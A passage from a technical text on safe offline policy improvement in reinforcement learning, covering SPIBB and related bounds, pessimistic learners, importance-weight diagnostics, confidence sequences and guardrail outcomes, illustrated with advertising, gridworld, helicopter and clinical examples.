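The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the model estimated from the log. As in HCPI, δ is a probability over datasets, because the proof uses an inequality that limits how often random data give a misleading estimate. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless describe their bounds as Bayesian.

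An earlier result, on which SPIBB builds, needs no copying but requires every pair to have at least

8V²L/(ζ²(1 − γ)²)

visits. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 8.2 million visits per pair. SPIBB's own theorem has a constant four times as large and asks for 32.8 million if the estimated gain gets no credit. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in their proof is unnecessary. Removing it would bring the number back to 8.2 million.

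Later work has lowered the threshold. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* cites a bound that replaces the term 2^|S| with a term that grows only with the square of the number of states. The printed formula divides by ζ, but SPIBB's theorem implies dividing by ζ², which the table uses. The paper also cites an even tighter bound based on the beta distribution.

| Formula | Visits per pair in the example |
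|---|---|
| Earlier count formula | 8.2 million |
| SPIBB theorem | 32.8 million |
| Later bound, squared number of states | 18.3 million |
| Later bound, beta distribution | 13.3 million |

The improvement is larger in bigger problems. With 1,000 states, the SPIBB theorem requires about 900 million visits, while the later bound, which contains the squared number of states, requires about 28 million.

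The experiments mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20. At a threshold of 20, the error term in SPIBB's theorem is 128. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the loss in these experiments, and the claim that a threshold of 10 or 20 is safe rests on simulations. The theory does support the design of the method. The earlier result depends on the least-visited pair in the log, which in most logs has hardly any visits, whereas SPIBB's error depends on a threshold that the analyst chooses. A higher threshold reduces the possible loss, and an infinite one leaves the baseline unchanged.

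Even with such a threshold, SPIBB can make the policy worse by chance. Suppose each visitor comes once and clicks on A with probability 0.2 and on B with probability 0.15. A log has 80 displays of A and 20 of B, so with N∧ = 20 neither counts as rare. In about one log in four, B has the higher click rate by chance. SPIBB then shows B to everyone, and the expected click rate falls from the baseline's 0.19 to 0.15. The loss is small, but it occurs in about a quarter of logs, which exceeds a limit of δ = 0.05.

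### The gridworld benchmark

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a 5-by-5 grid with moves in four directions. A move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise goes sideways or backwards. The only reward is 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The baseline performs at 0.4 and the best policy at 0.6. For each log size from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, they drew 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each and measured its true performance. They report the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1 percent.

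Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice, and the learner sometimes relied on a lucky outcome from one of them. A method that plans for the worst plausible model did even worse. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of going to the goal.

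The relaxed version of SPIBB had one of the two highest means, and its worst 1 percent of runs stayed above the baseline. The strict version did slightly worse and fell a little below the baseline with 10 trajectories and a low threshold. The other method with a high mean subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely seen state-action pairs, and it needed precise tuning. With a penalty factor of 0.003, it did very well on average but had some disastrous runs on small logs. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal.

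HCPI was cautious with small logs, stayed well below the best policy with large ones and was nearly safe in its worst runs. However, these results come from an unusual value of δ. Laroche and colleagues tried ten values and chose 0.9, which their appendix describes as a confidence of only 0.1. Their t-test formula then puts the "lower bound" about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound for the candidate in the running example would be 0.425, above its true performance of 0.38. Such a bound favours policies with uncertain estimates.

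The benchmark's version of HCPI also computed the bound for 11 mixtures of the trained policy and the baseline on the test data, and returned the mixture with the highest bound. Because it used the test data to choose among mixtures instead of testing one fixed candidate, it had no guarantee even at a sensible δ. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that SPIBB finds better policies than this version of HCPI, but it does not measure the safety of HCPI at δ = 0.05. A correct version would probably have kept the baseline more often, with fewer errors and a lower mean. The tuning used the true performance of the trained policies, which a firm with only a log cannot observe.

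SPIBB's theory also requires that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues collected it with a random policy, both versions still did better than their competitors, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer. The strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one. Dropping rare actions usually helps when a sensible baseline collects the data, because the actions it takes frequently tend to be good. How often a random policy takes an action doesn't indicate whether the action is good.

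SPIBB is most useful to a firm whose current policy is already good. On randomly generated environments with a very good baseline, only SPIBB avoided serious losses in its worst runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning was safer and did better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious when the logs were small.

### The helicopter task

The second test has a continuous state, which consists of a simulated helicopter's position and velocity in two dimensions. The policy chooses among nine thrusts, and random disturbances affect the flight. The episode ends when the helicopter leaves the area, with a reward between −1 and 10 that depends on how close it is to a target corner, or when it flies too fast, with a reward of −1.

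Exact states almost never recur here, so Laroche and colleagues used *pseudo-counts*. Each logged step with the same action adds 1 minus the distance between its state and the current state to the count, or nothing if that distance is more than 1. They combined these counts with a neural network for the action values and ran the method 300 times for each setting.

The ordinary version of the network did much worse than the baseline. With SPIBB, the mean improved significantly at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10 percent of runs improved at thresholds of 8 or more. So the rule can work with neural networks, but pseudo-counts have no proven link to the network's error. They also depend on a measure of distance, which makes sense for helicopters but is harder to define for website visitors. An analyst would have to decide, for example, how many days since the last visit equal a change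 of city.

### Counts or importance weights

Laroche and colleagues prefer counts to importance sampling mainly because counts scale better to long trajectories. If the largest return V stays fixed, SPIBB's possible loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of the horizon. The required number of visits then grows roughly with the square of the horizon, not exponentially.

In the running example with 20 visits per person, ordinary importance sampling with a normal approximation needs about 46 million trajectories. If each visit number is treated as a state and 1/(1 − γ) is set to 20, the SPIBB theorem requires about 27 million displays of each advertisement at every visit. Since B is shown with probability 0.2, this means about 136 million trajectories. Increasing the number of visits to 40 multiplies the required trajectories by roughly seven for SPIBB and by about a million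 for importance sampling. SPIBB's use of counts is clearly better for very long trajectories, but neither method is practical at 20 steps. At two steps, the safety test needs only hundreds or thousands of trajectories.

Unlike SPIBB, importance sampling does not require a finite number of states or a complete record of each one. If the recorded states leave out something relevant, SPIBB's action values can be wrong no matter how high the counts are.

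### Soft limits on change

The count rule treats a pair with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as fully reliable. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget ε for every state. If e(s, a) is the possible estimation error for a pair, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions.

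The error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Suppose that in the four-action example it is 1 for the rare actions and 0.2 for the others, which have 25 times as many visits. Some possible policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Average estimated value | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 2.6 | 0 |
| Strict rule (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2) | 3.0 | 0.16 |
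| Relaxed rule (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| Slightly more of action 4 (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3) | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| Only action 4 (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4.0 | 1.04 |

The soft version can therefore slightly increase the probability of a promising rare action, which is not possible in either version of SPIBB. An exact algorithm solves a small linear programme in each state. A faster one repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain in value per unit of error. The main algorithms plan in an estimated model, but Nadjahi and colleagues also give a model-free target, which averages Q over the new policy's actions.

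The simpler of the two proven guarantees limits the loss to εV/(1 − γ), provided the new policy has an estimated advantage over the baseline in every state. The algorithms meet this condition if they update the policy only once. With γ = 0.95, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. In the gridworld, the policy could then move less than 0.3 percentage points of probability between two actions when their state-action pairs have 20 visits each. Later experiments set ε to 0.5 or more, which permits a loss at least ten times the largest possible return.

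The other guarantee covers repeated updates, but its error grows with the cube of the horizon. It also holds only if an action with a small estimation error does not lead to states where the errors are much larger. The analyst cannot check this condition from the log because it depends on the true transition probabilities.

### When the baseline policy is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline policy as an input. If people made the decisions, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates their policy from how often they took each action in each state. The paper proves that this adds an error that shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, regardless of how many steps each contains. In the example with 25 states, limiting the additional loss to 0.1 and the increase in δ to 0.05 would require about 25 million trajectories. The proof also treats the estimated policy as if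 it had collected the data, although the policy was estimated from those data.

On random finite environments, estimating the baseline made little difference except when the logs were small. It mattered much more on the helicopter task, where the experiments used 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline scores 2.27 on this task.

| Method | Better than baseline, 3,000 steps | Mean score, 3,000 steps | Better than baseline, 10,000 steps | Mean score, 10,000 steps |
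|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft version, baseline estimated by a neural network | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Reward penalty for rare pairs | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

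With a log of 3,000 steps, the estimated baseline scored only 1.47, so copying it is not a safe choice. About 42 percent of the policies that SPIBB trained with this estimate were no better than the true baseline. Even when SPIBB trained with the true baseline, 7 percent were no better. Both results are much better than those of ordinary learning, but a firm that wants to keep this share below 5 percent cannot rely on the training method alone when its log is small.

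### Changing only a few decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) does not need a known baseline policy because it leaves most decisions to whoever makes them now. Its method changes the policy in a state only if some action there has at least N∧ visits and an estimated value at least as high as the current policy's average in that state. In all other states it returns "defer".

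This helps when a common action leads to many different situations. Suppose doctors gave a treatment 100 times in one state, and the patients then entered 100 different states. A method that penalises rare states rejects the treatment because each of those states was visited only once. But the average of the 100 returns that followed the treatment is good evidence of its value.

The version for discrete states is model-based because it estimates how the process moves from one decision point to the next. The version for continuous states is model-free. It averages the logged returns from similar states, so it evaluates each change as if the current policy made all later decisions.

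The guarantee for discrete states depends on the number of pairs that reach the threshold, not on the total number of pairs. In the gridworld example, the guarantee requires at most 304,000 visits, far fewer than SPIBB's 13 to 33 million. Sharma and colleagues used a threshold of 50 on hospital data. With that threshold, the same formula would allow a loss of 7.8 in the gridworld. The guarantee for continuous states also subtracts an error for treating neighbouring states as equal, and the analyst has to assume the size of that error.

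On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred to the doctors' policy more than 95 percent of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated value was higher than that policy's. This value is an off-policy estimate, so it does not prove that patients would do better. The small number of changes is still useful because doctors can review each one.

### Using extra knowledge about the environment

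*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* presents a model-based method for environments in which different state-action pairs share the same transition probabilities. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. If ten cells have eight visits each, SPIBB treats them all as rare at a threshold of 20, but pooling gives 80 visits. Before using any data, the method also removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of an alternative. The paper reports that these steps reduce the data needed by several orders of magnitude. The analyst must correctly identify which probabilities are equal, because pooling different ones would produce high counts but wrong estimates.

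SPIBB also assumes that the baseline is acceptable wherever SPIBB copies it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption for environments with known dangerous states. Its method is model-based and needs a list of the possible transitions, the unsafe states and the target states. It computes an interval for each transition probability from the log, then blocks actions whose worst-case chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state is too low.

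In experiments on four benchmarks, shielding usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. However, the method's intervals are wide when the log is small. For example, with 20 visits to a state-action pair in a 25-state grid where each action has four possible outcomes, its formula gives a margin of about 0.49 on either side of each estimate. With intervals this wide, the analyst has to choose between blocking many harmless actions and accepting a weak safety requirement.

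### Pessimistic model-free learners

Other model-free methods lower the estimated values of poorly supported actions instead of copying the baseline. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) adds a penalty for high values on actions that the new policy favours but the log seldom contains. For a single decision, a simple version minimises

half the mean squared error of Q + α × (average Q under the new policy − average Q in the log).

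The solution for each action is its average logged reward minus α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1), where β is the behaviour policy. For a whole policy, the penalty is α times the mean squared ratio minus 1. In the single-visit version of the running example, the penalty is α for the candidate that shows B with probability 0.6, 4α for "always B" and zero for the current policy. With α = 0.05, their penalised values are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.26 respectively, and the penalised value is highest when B is shown 68 percent of the time.

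If α is large enough to cover the errors in the log, the penalised value is a lower bound on the policy's performance. The current policy has no penalty, so a policy with a higher penalised value is then at least as good. But the penalty depends only on proportions, so 20 displays of B count as much as 20 million. For small changes to the current policy, the penalty grows with the square of the change while the apparent gain grows in proportion to it, so the learner always moves at least slightly towards the advertisement that looks better. With the earlier log of 80 displays of A and 20 of B, it would still make the policy worse about a quarter of the time. A larger α makes the loss smaller but not less frequent.

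An *adversarially trained actor-critic* is closer to robust baseline regret. The actor chooses a policy, and the critic selects, from the value functions that fit the log, the one that gives this policy the smallest gain over the behaviour policy. The actor can always keep the behaviour policy, which has a gain of zero under every value function. If the final policy's worst-case gain is at least zero and the true value function is among those considered, the policy is no worse than the behaviour policy.

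Both conditions are hard to verify when the value functions are neural networks. The set of functions may exclude the true one, the search for the worst function may stop too early, and the analyst must choose how well a function has to fit the log. The result also concerns the behaviour policy, which may be worse than the baseline if several policies produced the data.

In experiments, the outcome depended heavily on such settings. Sharma and colleagues built a problem with ten actions, where the usual action was mediocre, one was better and eight were very bad. CQL kept the mediocre action when the penalty was strong and took the risky ones when it was weak.

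*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* studies TD3+BC, a method that favours actions with high estimated value but penalises distance from the logged actions. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, its mean score was 66.6 in the strongest range of this penalty and 19.3 in the weakest. Replacing one large policy change with four smaller ones, each kept close to the previous policy, raised the score in the weakest range to 41.4. With another learning method, extra steps helped on some tasks but caused good policies to collapse on others. The paper also proves a lower limit on the improvement, but this limit subtracts twice the error of the learned values, which is unknown. The paper gives no probability that the final policy is better than the behaviour policy.

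### Testing a policy that stays close

SPIBB and the pessimistic methods are therefore better suited to training a candidate policy than to deciding whether to accept it. A firm can use any of them for the training step of HCPI, where a poorly chosen threshold or penalty does not affect the guarantee.

Staying close to the baseline also makes the test easier. Wherever the new policy copies the current one exactly, the importance ratio is 1. Suppose a treatment record contains 20 decisions and the new policy changes one of them, always choosing a treatment that doctors now choose with probability 0.2. The mean squared weight is 0.2 × 5² = 5. If the policy changed all 20 decisions in this way, the mean squared weight would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. If the new policy defers to the doctors at all other decisions, the hospital also needs their action probabilities only at the decisions that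 change.

The savings are smaller if the policy changes many decisions, because SPIBB gives all the free probability in a state to a single action. In the running example, SPIBB chooses "always B" from any log with enough displays of B, so the firm may still have to mix that policy with the current one before testing. If the firm is unsure which threshold to use, it can also train several policies on the training data, each with a different threshold, and test them in a fixed order from the highest threshold to the lowest.

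## Checking a verdict before and after deployment

Whoever must act on a reported pass or refusal usually sees an estimate, a lower bound and a baseline. All three can look normal when the log is faulty, and refusals that look alike can call for opposite responses. The analyst can compute a few more numbers from the same log to help tell these cases apart.

### Checks on the log and the weights

With overlap, the weights should average about 1. In the running example, a single weight has a variance of 3, so the mean weight over 1,000 trajectories has a standard error of 0.055. It should lie between about 0.89 and 1.11.

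Suppose the logging software recorded B's probability as 0.1 instead of 0.2, and A's as 0.9 instead of 0.8. The candidate's ratios become 0.6/0.1 = 6 for B and 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 for A. The visitors still saw B 20 percent of the time, which has these effects:

1. The mean ratio per visit is 0.8 × 0.444 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.556 instead of 1.
2. The mean weight over two visits is 1.556² = 2.42.
3. The mean of ratio times click is 0.8 × 0.444 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.671 per visit. Multiplying by the other visit's mean ratio gives an estimated performance of 1.04.

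The estimate of 1.04 cannot be the new policy's true performance, because no return can exceed 1. But Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that importance sampling estimates can exceed the largest possible return even without a logging error. In a log of ten visitors, one person who clicks on B twice adds 0.9 to the estimate. With 1,000 trajectories, however, the standard error is only 0.035, and chance cannot explain an estimate of 1.04.

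The opposite error is harder to notice. If the software recorded B's probability as 0.3, the estimate would be 0.25, and a good candidate would look slightly worse than the current policy. Only the mean weight, 0.73, would reveal the problem.

The mean weight can also be 1 when the probabilities are wrong. If someone recomputes them with the candidate policy by mistake, every weight is exactly 1 and the estimate is the log's plain average, 0.26. Comparing the recorded probabilities with how often each action occurs catches this error too. Wang (2026) proves in *The Certification Exponent* that a distribution of logged episodes can come from some environment only if the actions occur with their recorded probabilities after every possible history. A mismatch too large for chance is therefore evidence of an error in the log rather than of unusual visitors. With a recorded probability of 0.1,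 2,000 displays should include about 200 of B, give or take 13, but the log in the example would contain about 400. The analyst should also compare recorded probabilities with action frequencies within groups, such as new and returning visitors, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

The largest weight's share of the total shows how much the estimate depends on one person. In the two-visit example, it is less than 1 percent with 1,000 trajectories. In the 20-visit version, a log of 1,000 trajectories has a 43 percent chance of including someone who saw B at least 11 times. That person's weight is at least 346 and usually makes up more than half of the total. In the other 57 percent of logs, the mean weight is typically about 0.25. Either way, the log provides little evidence about the candidate, even if the software recorded everything correctly. The effective sample size summarises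 the same problem in one number, but it can be far too high when the log contains none of the largest weights.

If several policies produced the log, the analyst should also compute a separate estimate from each policy's data. With 1,000 trajectories from each of the two behaviour policies used earlier, the estimates have standard errors of 0.035 and 0.013. A difference between them of more than about 0.075 suggests a wrong probability, missing overlap or a change in the environment between the two periods. The analyst can also use the second policy's data to estimate the current policy's performance, which the firm has measured directly as 0.26. If the estimate is not close to that value, the firm should not trust the same calculation for the candidate.

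These checks do not weaken the guarantee if they can only block an approval, because they then cannot create a false one. Deleting trajectories with inconvenient weights or returns can weaken it, because this changes the data the bound depends on.

### Reading a refusal

A candidate can fail because it is bad, because it differs too much from the policies in the log, because there are too few trajectories, or because the bound is loose. In the running example, with a baseline of 0.26, typical results look like this:

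| Reason | Candidate and test data | Estimate | Effective sample size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad candidate | B with probability 0.1, 1,000 trajectories | 0.23 | 886 | 0.214 (t-test) |
| Too different | Always B, 400 trajectories | 0.50 | 16 | 0.251 (t-test) |
| Too few trajectories | B with probability 0.6, 150 trajectories | 0.38 | 38 | 0.230 (t-test) |
| Loose bound | B with probability 0.6, 1,000 trajectories | 0.38 | 250 | 0.207 (empirical Bernstein) |

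The bad candidate has a large effective sample size and an estimate below the baseline. Its 95 percent upper bound, 0.246, is also below 0.26, so more data would not help. The firm has to improve the training instead.

The candidate policy "Always B" has a high estimate, but its effective sample size is only 4 percent of the log. Collecting more trajectories increases the effective sample size but not its share of the log. The usual remedy is to mix the candidate with the current policy, or to collect data with a policy between the two.

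When the only problem is that the log is too small, the effective sample size is a reasonable share of the log's size and the estimate is well above the baseline. But noise can hide this pattern. With 150 trajectories, the standard error is 0.09, so an estimate of 0.25 could come from a good or a bad candidate.

Wide disagreement between bounds on the same data suggests that at least one of them is loose. For the candidate in the last row, the t-test gives 0.322 and the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.207. In a more extreme case, the simulated marketing problem of Thomas and colleagues, Hoeffding's lower bound never rose above −22 clicks per visitor, even with up to 20 million trajectories.

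A refusal can be permanent when the log lacks some of the candidate's actions. Wang proves that such a candidate can pass a valid test only if it would still beat the current policy with the worst possible reward after every missing action. This is why, as explained earlier, a candidate that shows both A and B can never pass a test based on a log from a policy that always shows A.

### What to change after a refusal

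Since a second attempt needs new test data, the firm can add the used test data to the training set, choose a new candidate and a new bound, and reserve new trajectories for the next test.

The prediction that Thomas and colleagues use to choose a candidate can also show how large the next test should be. For the candidate in the running example, the t-test needs

m = 1.645² × 1.237/0.12² = 232

trajectories for a typical bound that just reaches the baseline. The candidate would then pass only about half the time. For a chance of roughly 80 percent, the firm should plan for about 530. It should also allow for an overestimated gain, since training favours candidates that were lucky on the old data. If the true gain were 0.08 instead of 0.12, even a 50 percent chance would require 523 trajectories.

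The calculation may show that a test is not worthwhile. *SNPL* (2025) tests for improvement in a main goal together with limits on other outcomes. In its real-world case study on user retention, which had 13,000 observations, the signal-to-noise ratio was as low as 0.008 for some candidates and outcomes. If this ratio is the effect divided by the standard deviation of one observation, as is usual, the effect was about 0.9 standard errors, and an even chance of passing at δ = 0.05 would require about 42,000 observations. It may be better to look for a policy with a larger effect.

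### When the environment has changed

Every bound so far assumes that future visitors will behave like those in the log. Suppose the click rate for B fell steadily from 0.85 to 0.15 while the firm collected its log, perhaps because the advertisement lost its novelty. The average is still 0.5, so the estimate is 0.38 and the candidate passes. But if the rate stays at 0.15, the candidate will perform worse than the current policy, at 0.17 compared with 0.19.

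Splitting the log by time into two halves of 500 trajectories reveals the change. The estimate is about 0.485 for the first half and 0.275 for the second, nearly three standard errors apart. The same split could easily miss a smaller change.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, measured how much harm such changes do. They simulated a recommender system in which users' interests follow a seasonal cycle, and compared an ordinary safety test with a method that forecasts performance. Both had a 5 percent limit on approving a policy worse than the existing one. The results are averages over many settings of each algorithm:

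| Speed of change | Errors, ordinary test | Errors, forecasting with a test | Errors, forecasting without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when the environment changed slowly. Faster changes made returns vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the test kept the existing policy more often.

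Their method has four steps:

1. Use per-decision importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Randomly flip the signs of the errors around the curve many times and refit it each time. This procedure, called the *wild bootstrap*, shows how uncertain the forecast is.
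4. Approve the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the existing policy's forecast, with half of the permitted error for each bound.

The forecast depends on a smooth trend, so a sudden change, such as a redesigned website, can make it wrong. The method also assumes the policy's own actions do not cause the change. Its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many episodes, which may partly explain why some error rates exceeded 5 percent. When nothing changed, the ordinary test produced larger improvements than the forecasting method, 0.85 against 0.62, so a firm should have some reason to expect a trend before using the forecasting method. All the experiments were simulations, and in one, on insulin doses, the trend did not fully satisfy the method's assumptions.

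A simpler check is to calculate how much the distribution of returns could change before the policy would no longer pass. In their 2021 paper, Chandak and colleagues assume that the probability of a return at or below any given value changes by no more than ε. For returns between 0 and 1, the mean can then fall by at most ε. In the running example, a lower bound of 0.322 still meets a fixed target of 0.26 if ε is at most 0.062. Nobody can tell from the log whether the real change will stay within that limit, but people who know the business can judge whether it is likely to.

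### When the reward leaves something out

A policy can pass a test that is correct about the recorded reward and still do worse at what the firm wants. Suppose 10 percent of clicks on A lead to a purchase, and 3 percent of clicks on B do. Each display then brings an average of 0.02 purchases for A and 0.015 for B. The candidate raises the click rate from 0.26 to 0.38 but lowers purchases per visit from 0.019 to 0.017.

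If the log also contains purchases, the analyst can estimate them with the same weights. The analyst should therefore report a pass on clicks together with estimates for the other outcomes the firm cares about. *SNPL* calls such outcomes guardrails and requires the new policy to meet limits on them. The firm has to choose the outcomes and limits before the test, because searching afterwards for an outcome that looks good repeats the multiple-comparisons problem.

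### When a better average hides worse outcomes

Suppose a trial randomly gave each of 400 patients one of two treatments and scored each outcome as 0, 0.5 or 1. The candidate policy gives everyone the new treatment.

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 0.5 | Outcome 1 | Average | Average of the worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| New treatment | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.65 | 0 |

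The new treatment easily passes a test of the average outcome, but six times as many patients have the worst outcome. The last column shows the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common measure of how bad the worst cases are.

Chandak and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. For any value ν, the estimated probability of a return at or below ν is

F̂(ν) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ, summed over the trajectories with a return of at most ν.

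In the trial, patients who received the new treatment have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 0. Typically, 60 of the 200 patients on the new treatment have an outcome of 0, so F̂(0) = 60 × 2/400 = 0.30. An approximate 95 percent lower bound is 0.24, which is still far above the old treatment's rate of bad outcomes.

To get exact bounds on several features of the distribution at once, Chandak and colleagues do the following:

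1. Choose several values of ν and compute upper and lower bounds on the probability at each, with error probabilities that add up to at most δ.
2. Extend these bounds to the values in between, which is possible because the probability can only rise as ν increases.
3. Among all the distributions that fit within the bounds, find the one with the lowest mean, median or CVaR.

The bounds all come from the same set of distributions, so they hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. In simulations, the bounds on the mean were competitive with the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues. Bounds on the variance and CVaR needed more data than bounds on the median because the variance and CVaR depend more on rare returns. A bootstrap version gave much tighter bounds, but its coverage is only approximate.

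The overall distribution of outcomes can look good even when a new policy harms a particular group. If the policy improves one group's outcomes and worsens another's by the same amount, the overall distribution may not change. Only a separate test for each group, like the one for frail patients described earlier, would reveal the harm.

### Looking at the data more than once

A pass is also misleading if the analyst kept testing until the candidate passed. Suppose a candidate performs exactly at the baseline, so an approximate test with δ = 0.05 approves it 5 percent of the time. If the firm doubles the log after a failure and tests all the data again, the probability of approval rises to about 8 percent, and further tests raise it more.

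Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. When an inconclusive result leads to more data collection, the final sample size depends on the data. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem because all of its bounds hold together:

Pr( Lₜ ≤ ρ(π) for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

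where Lₜ is the lower bound after t trajectories. The firm can look after every visitor and adopt the candidate as soon as the bound reaches the baseline, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues call gated deployment.

The betting test described earlier already has this property, because a bad candidate's stake has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bet on each trajectory may depend on earlier trajectories, but not on that trajectory itself.

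The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also allows the logging policy to change as it learns, as long as it always records the action probabilities. The method doesn't require knowing the largest possible weight. This helps in a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, so a bound based on the largest weight, 1,000, would be much wider than necessary.

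These confidence sequences can also subtract a prediction of the reward, as the doubly robust estimator does, with the prediction capped so that no term falls below −k. A higher cap makes the bounds tighter in large samples and looser in small ones. When performance changes over time, the sequences can track its average so far, but they do not forecast future performance.

Like the earlier *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), this work covers problems with a single decision per person. A trajectory with few steps can also count as one decision if its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same confidence sequences to find the best of several policies.

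### Confidence sequences for several decisions

Wang studies tests of this kind for policies that make several decisions and may use the whole history. The paper proves that every valid test needs, on average, at least

ln(1/δ)/K*

trajectories to approve a better policy. To find K*, consider all the environments in which the candidate is no better than the current policy. K* measures how closely any of them could imitate the real log, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A close imitation makes K* small and the test long.

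In the running example, K* is about 0.04, so any valid test of the candidate's gain needs at least about 75 trajectories on average at δ = 0.05. Betting only on the weighted gain, D = (w − 1) × R, would take about 230. Wang shows that the difference comes from a second kind of bet, on which action the logging policy will choose. Because the action probabilities are known, these bets neither win nor lose on average in any environment. But they can offset some of the losses from the main bet, so the analyst can bet more on the gain without the stake becoming negative.

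On small simulated problems, Wang's test needed 1.13 to 1.64 times the theoretical minimum number of trajectories. Simpler betting methods needed up to 4.1 times as many trajectories as Wang's test on the main test problems. On a set of memory tasks, bounds like those in HCPI needed 9 to 52 times as many as Wang's test or failed, partly because the experiment tested those bounds only at certain sample sizes. At δ = 0.05, Wang's test wrongly approved 2.5 percent of policies across 21 problems designed to make errors likely.

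The exact method is practical only for problems with up to a few thousand possible episodes. A faster version handles larger problems but is less efficient. On a task with a 40-step delay and a gain of 0.02, it approved the better policy in only 60 percent of runs, each with about 65,000 trajectories. Extra assumptions can reduce the data needed, but in one experiment, a test that relied on a false assumption approved a policy that was no better than the baseline every time it was run.

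A confidence sequence covers repeated looks at only one candidate. Each new candidate needs its own stake and, as in any series of tests, separate test data and a share of δ. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) instead limits the expected number of updates that make the deployed policy worse. If this expected number is at most 0.05, the probability of any such update is also at most 0.05. The paper considers a choice between two actions, with training data that do not depend on which policy the firm deploys.

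### The digital marketing case

The marketing experiment by Thomas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is an example of a decision made in stages. They built a simulator from records of a Fortune 50 company's website and used it to produce all the trajectories in the experiment. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy received 31 numbers describing the user and chose between two groups of advertisements.

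| Stage | Data | 95 percent lower bound, clicks per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, for comparison | 1 million trajectories | 0.0765 (measured average) |
| First test of the new policy | 2 million from the current policy | 0.077 |
| Second test | 5 million from the current policy | 0.0803 |
| After deployment in the simulator | The same 5 million and 1 million from the new policy | About 0.081 |

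The published caption gives the last figure as 0.81, which is evidently a mistake because the new policy's true performance is about 0.086. Thomas and colleagues also plotted the confidence for every possible lower bound, so that a manager could see both the risk of a loss and the chance of a larger gain.

Each of the three bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15 percent. The real error rate is probably much lower because the bounds are very conservative. A confidence sequence would have kept the overall limit at 5 percent.

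The last stage also shows why a firm should analyze new data separately as well as pooling it with old data. If clicks on different visits are roughly independent, the empirical Bernstein bound from the 1 million new trajectories alone would be about 0.085, well above the pooled bound of 0.081. Pooling could also hide a failure. If the new policy had performed at only 0.070 after deployment, the average of all 6 million weighted returns would still have been about 0.083, above the baseline.

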